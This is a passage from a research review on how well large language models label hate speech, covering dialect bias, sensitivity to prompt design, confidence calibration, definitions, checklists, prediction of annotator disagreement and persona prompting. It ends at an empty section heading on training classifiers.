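Okpala and Cheng (2025) studied hate speech more directly in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. They had models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven datasets, then trained classifiers on the labels. The classifiers assigned tweets in African American English to classes such as "hate" and "offensive" more often than tweets in standard American English, and with more false positives. Real tweets in the two dialects may also differ in content, but Törnberg's matched messages rule out this explanation for the models' bias in general.

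Okpala and Cheng also told the models which dialect a tweet was in. The same hint had made human annotators less likely to call tweets in African American English offensive, but it led the models to label even more of them hateful or offensive. A remedy that works for people should therefore be tested on models before anyone uses it with them.

### Why some studies find missed hate instead

Several results seem to contradict the finding that models flag more than people. ChatGPT missed about a fifth of the implicit hate that Huang and colleagues gave it. Piot and colleagues reported that on *HateXplain*, Llama 3.1 8B missed about four hateful posts for every non-hateful post it flagged. The studies differ in their models, posts, questions and human labels. The best evidence about each factor comes from studies that vary only that factor.

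The choice of model can matter a lot. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) gave three small models the same 500 tweets. People had labelled 43% of them as hate speech.

| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets flagged | Share of all tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 32% | 24% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 5% | 60% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7% | 53% | 71% |

Mistral and Qwen flagged far more tweets than people did. Zephyr flagged exactly as many as people did, but only because it wrongly flagged as many tweets as it missed. It was wrong about more than a quarter of the tweets. A researcher who used Zephyr to estimate how common hate is in these tweets would get the right answer by luck, and might get a wrong one on a sample with a different share of hate.

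Zephyr also behaved differently when asked whether tweets in another set were offensive. It missed 73% of the offensive tweets and flagged only 3% of the others. The tweets and the question both changed, so either could explain the difference. Kotte suggests that some training makes models less likely to use harmful labels and other training makes them overuse those labels, but the three models differ in too many ways to test this.

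How models compare with people also depends on the posts. Mixtral, for example, over-flagged much more on *Latent Hatred* than on *ToxiGen*. The question matters too. The nine models that Sachdeva and Boudol tested were more likely than people to report hate speech, but often less likely to report a call for genocide in the same comments. For two of the models Kotte tested, even small changes to the prompt shifted the share of flagged tweets by about ten percentage points.

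The human reference is the hardest of these factors to compare across studies. Sachdeva and Boudol compare models with the median of a large crowd. Wang and Song compare them with HateCheck's definition, and by that standard all four of their models over-flagged general abuse such as "You are human garbage", which targets no protected group. Many people might call that sentence hate speech without a definition to follow. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 mini relabelled a set of texts written by language models. It changed 748 labels from not hateful to hateful and 270 from hateful to not hateful. GPT-5 mini therefore flagged more texts than the original annotators did, but the comparison can't show whose threshold was better.

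The same model can also over-flag some posts and miss hate in others. If a model relies too much on negative language near the name of a group, as Sachdeva and Boudol suspect, it will flag a headline about vandals who attack Black women. It may also miss a hateful post written in a neutral tone. One example is the tweet about a dismissed Palestinian journalist, which annotators called antisemitic but all eight models in the antisemitism study classified as harmless. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus doesn't mark which comments are implicit, so the low severities that Sachdeva and Boudol found are compatible with poor recall on implicit hate. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms on such headlines but make the model miss even more implicit hate.

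## How much do a model's labels depend on the prompt and the model chosen?

A researcher who uses a model to measure how much hate speech a set of tweets contains must decide, for example, whether to show it the tweets one at a time or in batches, and whether to ask one question about each tweet or several. Ideally, these choices would not affect the labels, because the tweets stay the same. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) measured how much the labels change with such choices in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*.

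### Seven models and twelve task designs

They used 3,000 tweets from the dataset of Davidson and colleagues, which Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had already given to new human annotators. Seven models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral judged whether each tweet contained offensive language and whether it contained hate speech. The researchers varied three features of the task:

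- **Questions:** both in one request with offensive language first, both in one request with hate speech first, or each in a separate request
- **Tweets:** one at a time or in batches of six
- **Confidence:** a label alone, or a label with a confidence score from 0 to 100%

These options combine into twelve task designs. Each model labelled all the tweets three times under every design, which produced about 756,000 labels for each question. The definitions and basic instructions stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of rewording them.

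The share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design. Averaged over the designs, it was 18.6% for GPT-5.4 and 39.8% for GPT-4o-mini. The human annotators had called about 30% of the same tweets hate speech, so one model flagged far fewer than people did and the other far more. (On the comments that Sachdeva and Boudol used, GPT-5.4 flagged slightly more readily than the median person, so even the direction of the difference can change with the task.)

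The same design change could also shift different models' labels in opposite directions. Batches of six raised the share labeled as hate speech by 11 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 9 points for Mistral Large 3, but lowered it by 4 points for Llama 3.1 70B. Researchers therefore can't correct for batching with one standard adjustment for every model.

Ordinary margins of error account only for random sampling, which gives a margin of about 1.7 points either way for 3,000 tweets. Reiter and colleagues calculate that the margin grows to 11.4 points with variation between runs and designs included, and to 17.7 points with the choice of model added. The variance is then 111 times as large, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 27 perfectly labelled tweets. Errors of this size can easily lead to false conclusions, a risk that *Large Language Model Hacking* measures directly.

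The 17.7-point figure is rough because the calculation treats the seven models as a random sample of all the models a researcher might use. Someone with good evidence for preferring one model faces less uncertainty. The tweets may also make the problem look larger than it is, since Kern and colleagues chose them to include varying levels of disagreement among the original annotators, and a random sample would probably contain fewer borderline cases.

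### Repeatable and stable labels

A model gave nearly the same labels each time it was run with the same design, with a median Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 across the three runs. The median Cohen's kappa was 0.76 between the same model's labels under different designs, and 0.54 between a model's labels and the human majority label. The table gives each model's average kappas for both offensive language and hate speech, except in the last column, which covers hate speech only.

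| Model | Between runs | Between designs | With human majority | Tweets whose label changed between designs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 15% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 30% |
| Llama 4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 36% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 72% |

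Repeating a prompt tests only the randomness in a model's answers, so a label can be repeatable and still change with the design. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of labeling a tweet "hate speech" under one design and a 3% chance under another. Three runs of either design will all give the same label about 91% of the time, yet the two designs will nearly always give opposite labels. Majority votes over repeated answers, such as the 30 per tweet that Patel and colleagues collected, reduce the randomness but can't reveal this disagreement between designs.

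Llama 4's labels were the most repeatable of the seven models', but it ranked only fifth in agreement with people. The models that changed their labels least between designs tended to agree most with people, so stability between designs was a better guide to agreement than repeatability. Seven models are too few to establish a general rule, and the study included no Claude or Gemini models.

### Human annotators and task design

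People's answers also depend on how researchers set up the task. Kern and colleagues randomly assigned 917 crowdworkers to five versions of it, with three workers per version labelling each tweet.

| Version of the task | Share of answers that were "hate speech" |
|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% |
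| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% |

The standard deviation of these five shares is 2.7 points for hate speech, and the equivalent figure for offensive language is 3.3 points. For the models, the standard deviation due to task design was 5.7 points for hate speech and 5.6 for offensive language. The crowdworkers weren't asked for confidence scores, so it is fairer to compare them with only the six model designs that didn't ask for scores either. Across those six designs, the standard deviations are 5.1 and 4.6 points, which are 1.9 and 1.4 times the human ones. The comparison is still imperfect, because only the models were sometimes given six tweets at once.

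The models labelled individual tweets more consistently across designs than the human annotators did. On hate speech, the majority labels from any two human versions agreed with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.48 to 0.60, below the models' median kappa of 0.76 between designs. Different people labelled each version, so many of the differences were personal and cancelled out over 3,000 tweets. A model's changes seem to have gone in the same direction more often, which shifts the label totals.

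Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by about 6 points. For the models, it raised that share by about 3 points when the question about offensive language came first. Trying out a task on people is therefore a poor way to predict how a model will respond.

Kern and colleagues also trained BERT on the labels from each version. The classifiers agreed with one another on hate speech (alpha 0.75 to 0.84) much more than the labels had. Training on thousands of answers apparently averaged out many of the differences between individual annotators.

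### Stated confidence

Reiter and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence identifies unreliable labels. They grouped labels by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with how often its labels matched a second source. If the stated confidence is accurate, about 90% of labels given with 90% confidence should match.

For hate speech, the average gap was 6 points when the second source was the same model under another design, 10 for another run of the same design, 11 for the human majority label, and 16 for a single annotator. GPT-5.4 was 94% confident on average, but its average gap with a single annotator was 17.5 points. High confidence is therefore better evidence that the model would repeat its answer than that a person would agree.

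Reiter and colleagues conclude that confidence scores can't replace a comparison of several designs. This is right for estimates of how common hate speech is, because a score doesn't show how far or in which direction another design would move the total. But the scores were quite good at identifying which tweets' labels changed. About 93% of the time, GPT-5.4's confidence was lower for a tweet whose hate speech label changed between designs than for one whose label stayed the same. For the other models, this figure ranged from 68% to 87%, where 50% is chance. A researcher could reasonably use low confidence to choose tweets for a person to check.

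The models' confidence scores also depend on the design of the prompt. Putting tweets in batches of six lowered the models' average confidence about offensive language by 6.6 points. Asking for a confidence score cut the share of tweets that Llama 3.1 8B labeled as hate speech by 12 points, but changed the share by less than 3 points for the other six models.

### The dataset's own definition

If a model applies a different definition of hate speech from the annotators, one possible remedy is to give it the definition the dataset's builders used. Melis and colleagues tried this with three fairly small models on HateCheck, DynaHate and the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The table gives macro-F1 first without a definition and then with the dataset's own.

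| Dataset | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Flan-T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | 0.85 → 0.77 | 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.72 → 0.76 |
| DynaHate | 0.72 → 0.74 | 0.56 → 0.54 | 0.61 → 0.62 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.79 → 0.77 | 0.74 → 0.75 |

Including a definition lowered the score in five of the nine cases. Mistral did worse with it on all three datasets and Flan-T5 did better on all three, so the effect seems to depend more on the model than on the definition. Llama's score dropped sharply on HateCheck as it wrongly flagged more harmless sentences, though contamination may have inflated its score without a definition.

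Including a definition of hate speech in the prompt can make a model's answers more repeatable without making them more accurate. With HateCheck's definition, Llama gave the same answer in all three runs for 94% of the sentences, up from 91%, but its macro-F1 fell.

The wording of a definition matters as well as its content. Melis and colleagues wrote a basic definition that, by their analysis, had the same elements as the one from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. On that corpus, Llama scored 0.71 with their version and 0.74 with the original.

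In a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Tailoring In-Context Learning Techniques for Definition-Based Hate Speech Detection*, Bateni (2026) compared prompts containing definitions with prompts containing labelled examples on HateCheck. Without examples, adding HateCheck's definition raised the macro-F1 of Gemma 2 2B from 0.75 to 0.83 but made almost no difference to Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 3B. With eight labelled examples in the prompt, adding the definition never improved the score significantly and often lowered it slightly.

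Examples helped most when Bateni chose the ones most similar to each test sentence. Llama's macro-F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.94 with these examples, but only to 0.84 with randomly chosen ones. HateCheck's sentences are built from templates, which makes this gain larger than it would be on real posts. For the sentence "I hate women", the most similar hateful example was "I despise women", which nearly reveals the correct label. Researchers labelling real posts will seldom have such close matches.

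### Laws and platform rules

A company or regulator may want a model to apply a particular rule, even where that rule differs from how the model usually labels hate speech. *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations* (Bunovska, 2026), another Delft bachelor's thesis, tested this with Bulgarian and Croatian law, Meta's and Reddit's policies, and two definitions built from an academic framework. Bulgarian law doesn't list gender or sexual orientation as protected characteristics, and Reddit's policy covers attacks on marginalised groups but not dominant ones. Bunovska therefore relabelled an extended version of HateCheck separately for each definition.

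The table gives the share of sentences outside each definition that two small models flagged as hateful, first without the definition in the prompt and then with it.

| Definition | Flan-T5-XL | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian law | 66% → 54% | 82% → 77% |
| Croatian law | 43% → 29% | 66% → 56% |
| Meta's policy | 43% → 32% | 66% → 70% |
| Reddit's policy | 54% → 39% | 74% → 68% |
| Framework, with exclusions | 60% → 49% | 78% → 78% |
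| Framework, without exclusions | 60% → 51% | 78% → 77% |

Adding definitions to the prompt usually reduced false alarms, but it changed only 7% to 10% of Flan-T5's labels and 5% to 7% of Qwen's, and it never raised F1 by more than 0.05. Even with the Bulgarian definition in the prompt, Flan-T5 flagged more than half of the sentences that the definition doesn't cover.

Bunovska concludes that laws and platform policies generally guide models better than framework definitions do, but the evidence is thin. With Flan-T5, about 90% of the label changes under the framework definitions were corrections, compared with 69% under Croatian law and 64% under Meta's policy. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the models started with more errors under some definitions than others. The new labels also came from matching each sentence to a list of components, which is much simpler than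 a court's reading of the law.

The models in these three studies have at most about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training). Larger models may follow definitions more closely, but Patel and colleagues found that the IHRA definition of antisemitism alone barely helped most of their models, including one with 70 billion parameters.

### Splitting the judgement into a checklist

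A definition asks the model to weigh several conditions at once. The ten yes-or-no questions of Girón and colleagues separate these conditions, and each goes in its own request so that one answer can't influence another. They ask about:

- a protected target and hostility towards it
- slurs, dehumanisation and blame for society's problems
- calls for exclusion, threats and incitement to violence
- whether the writer endorses the message or only quotes it, and whether members of the group would feel attacked

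A decision tree then turns the ten answers into a label. It works like a flow chart, and it learns from human-labelled posts which answers to check and in what order.

The checklist did better than a single direct question in 37 of 40 comparisons across eight models and five datasets. It raised Mistral 24B's AUC from 0.63 to 0.80 on HateXplain and from 0.88 to 0.96 on HateCheck. The exceptions came from the smallest Llama model and a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B.

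But the comparison doesn't show that splitting the judgement caused the improvement. Each checklist question came with an explanation and worked examples, and the decision tree was trained on human labels from other datasets. The direct question had none of this. A fairer test would give the same explanations and examples to a model that makes a single judgement.

The checklist has a clearer advantage over ordinary training when a model is tested on a different dataset from the one that supplied its training labels. Mistral 24B trained directly on *HateXplain* scored 0.52 on HateCheck, whereas a checklist tree trained on the same labels scored 0.95. The tree learns only how to combine the ten answers, so it can't learn the vocabulary of one dataset. The advantage was much smaller or absent for some other models and training sets.

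A checklist also makes it easier to see where a label came from. In one post in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the writer calls readers "lunatics" and asks who they would want protecting a pride parade from armed conservative Muslims. Mistral answered "yes" to the questions about slurs, dehumanisation, blame and exclusion, and the tree labelled the post hateful, but the gold label was "not hateful". Girón and colleagues defend the checklist's label. But Mistral based its answer about slurs partly on "lunatics", which isn't a slur for any of the groups in the post. A reader can spot this mistake in the checklist answers, which would be harder with a single "yes".

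Nobody has tested whether checklist labels are more stable than direct ones when the wording changes. Each of the ten questions is itself a prompt, so rewording one could change its answer. That change may or may not alter the label the tree produces.

### Wording and implicit hate

Labels for implicit posts may well depend more on the prompt's wording than labels for explicit ones. A small shift in a model's threshold for hate speech affects borderline posts most, and a post that hints at its hateful meaning is more likely to be borderline than an open threat. This is untested. Reiter and colleagues kept the wording constant, and their tweets aren't labelled as explicit or implicit hate.

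The closest evidence comes from Melis and colleagues, who added a sentence to some definitions saying that hate speech can be implicit and can use irony, stereotypes or misinformation. On a group of HateCheck sentences with more indirect phrasing, Mistral's error rate was 21% with the basic definition and 16% with one that included both this sentence and a list of protected characteristics. But the longer definition also cut the error rate on hate with altered spellings from 26% to 20%. Altered spellings have nothing to do with irony, so the longer definition may simply have made Mistral more likely to flag any kind of hate.

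Llama's results fit this explanation. With the longer definition, the share of indirect sentences it missed fell from under 2% to 0.4%, while its error rate on harmless sentences that resemble hate rose from 60% to 67%.

These indirect sentences are also a poor stand-in for implicit hate, since one of them says openly that Black people are "lesser beings". A proper test would give several models the same explicit, implicit and harmless posts, reword the prompt in the same ways for each model, and count how often the labels change in each class. It should also match the posts by how much human annotators disagreed about them. Otherwise, a difference between explicit and implicit hate might only show that models change their labels more often on posts that annotators disagree about.

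## Can a model reproduce the spread of human judgements?

Suppose three of five annotators call a post hateful and two do not. The gold label is "hateful", and a model that gives this label is scored as fully correct, however divided the annotators were. A more faithful answer would be that about 60% of people find the post hateful. A company could use that figure to send divisive posts to a human moderator, and a researcher could use it to report how contested a set of posts is.

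### Scoring a predicted split

A soft label keeps the votes as shares, here 60% hateful and 40% not hateful. To score a model against it, researchers often use cross-entropy, which is lower for better predictions. If *p* is the share of people who said "hateful" and *q* is the share that the model predicts, then:

cross-entropy = −[p × ln(q) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − q)]

The table compares three predictions with the 3–2 vote. The last column gives the Manhattan distance, the sum of the gaps between the predicted and actual shares for the two labels.

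| Predicted share "hateful" | Matches the majority label? | Cross-entropy | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 1.23 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | Yes | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.45 | No | 0.72 | 0.30 |

Scored by majority label, 0.95 is right and 0.45 is wrong. Scored against the votes, 0.45 is much the better prediction.

Cross-entropy can be misleading when annotators disagree more about some posts than others. Lower scores are better, yet a perfect prediction for this post scores 0.67, while a prediction of 0.60 for a post that all five annotators called hateful scores 0.51, despite being 40 percentage points off. In the third round of Learning with Disagreements, a competition to predict annotators' votes, the organisers replaced cross-entropy with distance measures because earlier work had found that it behaves counterintuitively (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at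 NLPerspectives*).

Five votes are also a small sample. Even if a model correctly predicted that exactly 60% of all possible annotators would call a post hateful, its prediction would differ from the share among five random annotators by about 17 percentage points on average. Many datasets have even fewer votes per post. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), which tests using models' probabilities instead of single labels, draws on 3,000 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They have 7,082 votes in total, and 379 of them ended in a tie.

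### Probabilities, repeated answers and stated shares

The simplest way to get a split from a model is to read its probability of answering "yes" as a share of votes, but the two are different quantities. If 60% of a large population finds a post hateful, a model can reasonably assign a 95% probability to "hateful" being the majority label, but 95% is a very poor estimate of the share of people who find the post hateful. Confidence scores are often unreliable even as estimates of whether a label is correct. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, found that models labelling hate speech were so overconfident that their stated certainty could not be trusted.

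Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared two other methods. In one, they asked a model ten times for the most likely human label and counted its answers as votes. In the other, they asked it directly what proportion of annotators would say "yes". They tested models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters on five datasets, including the Gab Hate Corpus. The other four covered emotions in posts and preferences between chatbot answers.

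Asking for the proportion was better than repeated answers at identifying the posts on which people disagreed in 95% of 120 matched comparisons. Repeated answers were usually better at predicting the majority label. However, the prompt put repeated answers at a disadvantage in measuring disagreement because it asked for the *most likely* label. A model that correctly predicted a 60/40 vote for "hateful" should have answered "hateful" all ten times. Asking for the model's own opinion might produce more varied answers, but the models that Reiter and colleagues tested mostly repeated themselves on that kind of question too.

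### The effect of reasoning

Ni and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helps. They compared ordinary models answering without reasoning first, the same models told to reason step by step, and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which learned to reason at length by solving problems with checkable answers. The table gives their results for the Gab Hate Corpus when the prompt contained no examples. The first three rows are averages over five model sizes. The last row is DeBERTa, a small BERT-style model they trained to predict the share of annotators who labelled a post hateful.

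| | Correlation with human disagreement, random posts | Average gap from human share, random posts | Average gap, divided posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0.36 | 22.9 points | 23.3 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.36 | 20.3 points | 20.7 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 family | 0.37 | 17.7 points | 22.2 points |
| DeBERTa, trained on votes | 0.55 | 11.5 points | 25.6 points |

Ni and colleagues conclude that the kind of training used for DeepSeek-R1 makes models worse at predicting disagreement. Across all five datasets, the R1 models won only 18% of the comparisons on divided posts. But the evidence is much weaker for hate speech, where the R1 models did slightly better than immediate answers on all three measures and lost to step-by-step reasoning only on divided posts.

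On the divided Gab posts, no prompted model beat a program that answered "50%" every time. In the posts Ni and colleagues chose as divided, between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority, so this program would never be more than 16.7 points off. The smallest average gap for any prompted model was 17.0 points. A model can do fairly well on such posts by giving cautious answers to everything, which would explain why DeBERTa, the best on random posts, was the worst here.

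The correlation on random posts is more informative, because a model has to identify which posts divide people. The best prompted model reached only 0.46 on these posts. Some of that correlation probably comes from separating clearly harmless posts from the rest, which is easy.

Ni and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on 40 posts for which DeepSeek-R1 and an ordinary model, DeepSeek-V3, gave different predictions. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines and relied on the assumption that everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's covered how people from different backgrounds might react. R1's assumption would suit well-trained annotators with detailed rules, but not a dataset of personal opinions. All these models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better.

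### Answering as someone else

Another approach is to give the model a persona, for example by telling it to answer as a 45-year-old Black woman. A researcher could run many personas and count their answers as votes. *From Self to Other* (Piot and Parapar, 2026) describes early work in which GPT-3, prompted with people's backgrounds, gave answers distributed much like those of the corresponding groups. Later results for hate speech are considerably worse.

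In *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, Giorgi, Cima and colleagues gave Solar, a model with about 11 billion parameters, the background of each annotator in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Solar then labelled the same posts as that person, producing about 136,000 labels. For each pairing of an annotator trait with a targeted group, they compared the labels from annotators with the trait to those from annotators without it. The annotators' labels differed significantly in 900 of the 1,950 pairings (46%), but Solar's differed in only 65 (3%).

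The human figure may be somewhat inflated, since each person labelled about 17 posts and a few unusually strict people can make a small group look strict. But this effect is far too small to explain the gap. Solar mostly gave the same label whichever person it was imitating.

When personas did differ, their differences usually didn't match those between people. In 36 pairings, both people and personas showed a significant difference. Giorgi and colleagues measured its direction and strength on a scale from −1, where annotators with the trait always gave the milder label in a disagreement, to +1, where they always gave the harsher one. The correlation between people and personas was −0.105. With 36 cases, this rules out a strong positive relationship but not a weak one. Personas matched people better on how often the two sets of labels differed (a correlation of 0.49). Three other small models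 gave similar results.

Other models exaggerate the differences between people. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) used the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 personality types. It asked 293 students and university staff whether each of 20 tweets was hate speech. People of type ESFP judged 67.5% of the tweets to be hate speech, and people of the similar type ENFP more than 60%. When Qwen2.5 7B labelled a much larger set of tweets from the same source, its ESFP persona labelled every tweet as hate speech, and its ENFP persona labelled 63% of them differently.

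The survey had only about 18 people per type, too few to tell us much about any one type. Still, the gap between types was much larger among the models' personas than among people, where it was a few points. The four models tested were also more confident that a tweet was hateful when playing analytical types, whereas in the survey the more emotional types tended to flag more tweets.

### When personas seem to help

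Personas can make a model's labels more accurate without making them more like the labels of the people the personas describe. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) gave three models 21 personas and had the models label 500 posts from *HateXplain* as normal, offensive or hate speech. On a scale where neighbouring classes are one step apart, Mistral Medium's average error without a persona was 0.72 steps. Eleven personas reduced this error significantly, and the best, an atheist, reduced it to 0.55.

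A persona described only as "not lonely" did as well as the atheist one. Loneliness has no obvious connection with recognising hate speech, so the personas probably helped by making Mistral flag less. Flagging less could improve its results considerably because 301 of the posts were normal. A program that called every post normal would have been off by 0.65 steps, which is better than Mistral without a persona. For Qwen3 32B, 16 of the 21 personas made the labels significantly worse.

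*HateXplain* doesn't record its annotators' backgrounds, so the experiment can't show whether a Black persona answers like Black annotators. Piot and Parapar could test this on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. They measured agreement between two groups of people by computing Cohen's kappa between the groups' majority labels, then did the same for pairs of personas.

| Groups compared | People | Nemo personas | Llama 3.1 8B personas | Llama predicting the other group |
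|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
| White and Black | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Christian and atheist | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Liberal and conservative | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Straight and gay | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

Nemo's amount of disagreement looks the most human here, and Piot and Parapar suggest that the model may suit tasks where differences between groups matter. But a similar amount of disagreement doesn't mean that the labels themselves are similar. In a later experiment, the kappa between Nemo's personas and the majority of all annotators was slightly below zero, so they agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

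In the last column, the prompt asks for a prediction about another group, for example by telling the model that it is a man and asking whether women would consider the comment hate speech. Llama did much better with this prompt. When it was given a female persona and asked to predict men's labels, its kappa with men's actual labels rose from 0.03 to 0.43. Its kappa with the majority of all annotators rose almost as much, from 0.04 to 0.39, so Llama seems mainly to have moved towards the general consensus. Its predictions for men and women also agreed with each other more than men's and women's actual labels do. Piot and Parapar warn that this may flatten real differences between groups.

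### The stereotype objection

Critics object that a persona reproduces a stereotype of a group's view instead of the range of views within the group. This can happen even if the model estimates the group's average perfectly. Suppose 55% of women and 45% of men would call a post hateful. A model that always gives the most likely answer would answer "yes" with a female persona and "no" with a male one, even though the groups differ by only 10 percentage points and each is almost evenly split.

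Models' reasoning can be openly stereotyped. Yang and colleagues used a post whose writer finds it amazing how "corporate" white South Africans look in their swimming costumes. Playing a person with no formal education, GPT-OSS 120B wrote "I ain't never been to school much" and called the post offensive. It called the same post hate speech when playing a highly educated person, offensive when playing a left-wing person and normal when playing a right-wing person. At least one of these four answers comes from a caricature, even though together they may look like a realistic spread of opinion.

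Defenders can reply that a researcher sometimes wants a group's average, and that a rough estimate may be better than ignoring the group. Some evidence supports this. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) reports that telling a Qwen model whether an annotator was LGBTQ+ raised its kappa with human toxicity ratings from 0.16 to 0.25. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) compared 11 models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. Before this training, naming a group moved a model's answers towards that group's judgements for every group tested. After the training, this still worked for white people and men, but naming women, Black people or Asian people moved the answers away from those annotators' judgements. The effect was worst for Black annotators' ratings of offensiveness.

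Stereotyping may therefore be avoidable when using personas. But most people use instruction-trained models, and these seem to do worst for several of the groups that hate speech often targets. Closer agreement with a group's average also doesn't show whether a model is stereotyping. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), a study of values rather than hate speech, found that demographic profiles brought five of seven models closer to group averages, and treats larger gains as a sign of heavier reliance on stereotypes. A gain could equally come from accurate knowledge of the group. Researchers need votes from individual members of the group to tell these apart, and they could also use those votes to train a model directly.

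### Learning from individual annotators

A model trained on individual votes can predict each annotator's label and combine the predictions into a soft label. Davani and colleagues developed such a model in 2022, with a shared representation of the text and a separate output for each annotator. Jury Learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced the same year, lets the operator choose the mix of annotators whose predicted votes decide the outcome.

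The Learning with Disagreements competition compared many such systems, although its 2025 datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrase and logical inference rather than hate speech. The three best systems all predicted each annotator's labels first and derived the soft labels from those predictions. The winner, Opt-ICL, put as many of an annotator's past labels as possible into the prompt. The runner-up, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), included ten. Past labels greatly improved Opt-ICL's predictions, while age, gender and other background information made almost no difference.

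This fits *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions* (2024), which found that demographics account for only a fraction of the mismatch between models and people in judging offensiveness, and that item difficulty also matters. A person's earlier answers directly show how strict they are.

Background information can still help a trained system. One competition entry, based on the small model RoBERTa, improved when given annotators' nationality and ethnicity. For hate speech, *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) found that adding demographics to a zero-shot prompt gave inconsistent or negative results. The most reliable method was to judge the text alone first, then make a limited adjustment for the annotator's background.

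The main drawback of learning from individual annotators is that researchers must first collect some labels from each of them. Every annotator in the competition's test data also appeared in the training data, so the results don't show how well these systems would predict the labels of new annotators.

### Combining answers to separate questions

Jradi, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2026), in *Attribute-Based Diagnosis of LLM Alignment With Hate Speech Annotations*, also tried personas and found that they made models less confident without bringing their answers closer to people's. Lower confidence helps only if the model becomes less sure about the posts that people disagree about.

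The models did better when they predicted the answer to each of the ten questions in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus separately. Small and large versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 tracked human answers well on insult, humiliation and attack or defence. On respect, sentiment and hate speech, their answers were negatively correlated with people's. A model that ignored the comments would show no correlation, so a consistent negative one may mean that the models mixed up the two ends of the scale.

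A statistical model can still use a reversed answer by giving it a negative weight. Jradi and colleagues combined the ten predictions in a ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small, and gave more weight to confident answers. The regression explained up to 71% of the variation in the corpus's hate scores (R-squared of 0.71), more than direct prompting did. According to Ostrowicki and Plisiecki, these scores have a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so the typical error would be about 1.2 points on a scale from roughly −8 to 6.

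This is a good result for estimating how hateful a comment is, but it doesn't predict how annotators will split, because the corpus's scores are designed to adjust for differences in their severity. To predict the split, a researcher would have to add those differences back, for example by using the Rasch model to estimate how many annotators are strict enough to flag a comment with a given score. Unlike the direct prompts, the regression was also trained on human scores, which may explain part of its advantage.

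### Predicting disagreement about implicit hate

Much less is known about implicit hate. Ni and colleagues don't separate explicit from implicit posts in their results for the Gab Hate Corpus, so the correlation for implicit posts could be much lower than the overall 0.46.

Selvaganapathy and Nasim tested models with political personas on both explicit and implicit hate speech. Models with strong safety training were more accurate than "uncensored" ones (69.0% compared with 64.1%), but personas changed their answers less. All the models had serious trouble with irony. The models that personas influence most may therefore also misread more posts, in which case some of the variety in their answers would be error rather than opinion.

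The competition's irony dataset gives a rough idea of how hard it is to predict how individuals read indirect language. It contains 18,778 short exchanges from Twitter and Reddit in nine languages, and 506 annotators judged whether the replies were ironic. Opt-ICL's predictions of the share of annotators who called a reply ironic were off by about 21 points on average, compared with 26 points for a simple program that gave every exchange the same prediction. With around five votes per exchange, a good part of that error was unavoidable. On individual votes, Opt-ICL was wrong 28.9% of the time, compared with 31.6% for a program that always gave the most common label.

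## When can model labels replace human labels?

How accurate a model's labels need to be depends on their use. A classifier trained on thousands of labels can average out scattered mistakes. Statistical comparisons are more easily distorted, because errors that are more common in one group of posts than in another can make the groups appear to differ when they don't. In moderation, each mistake affects someone, who either loses a harmless post or keeps seeing abuse.

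### Training a classifier

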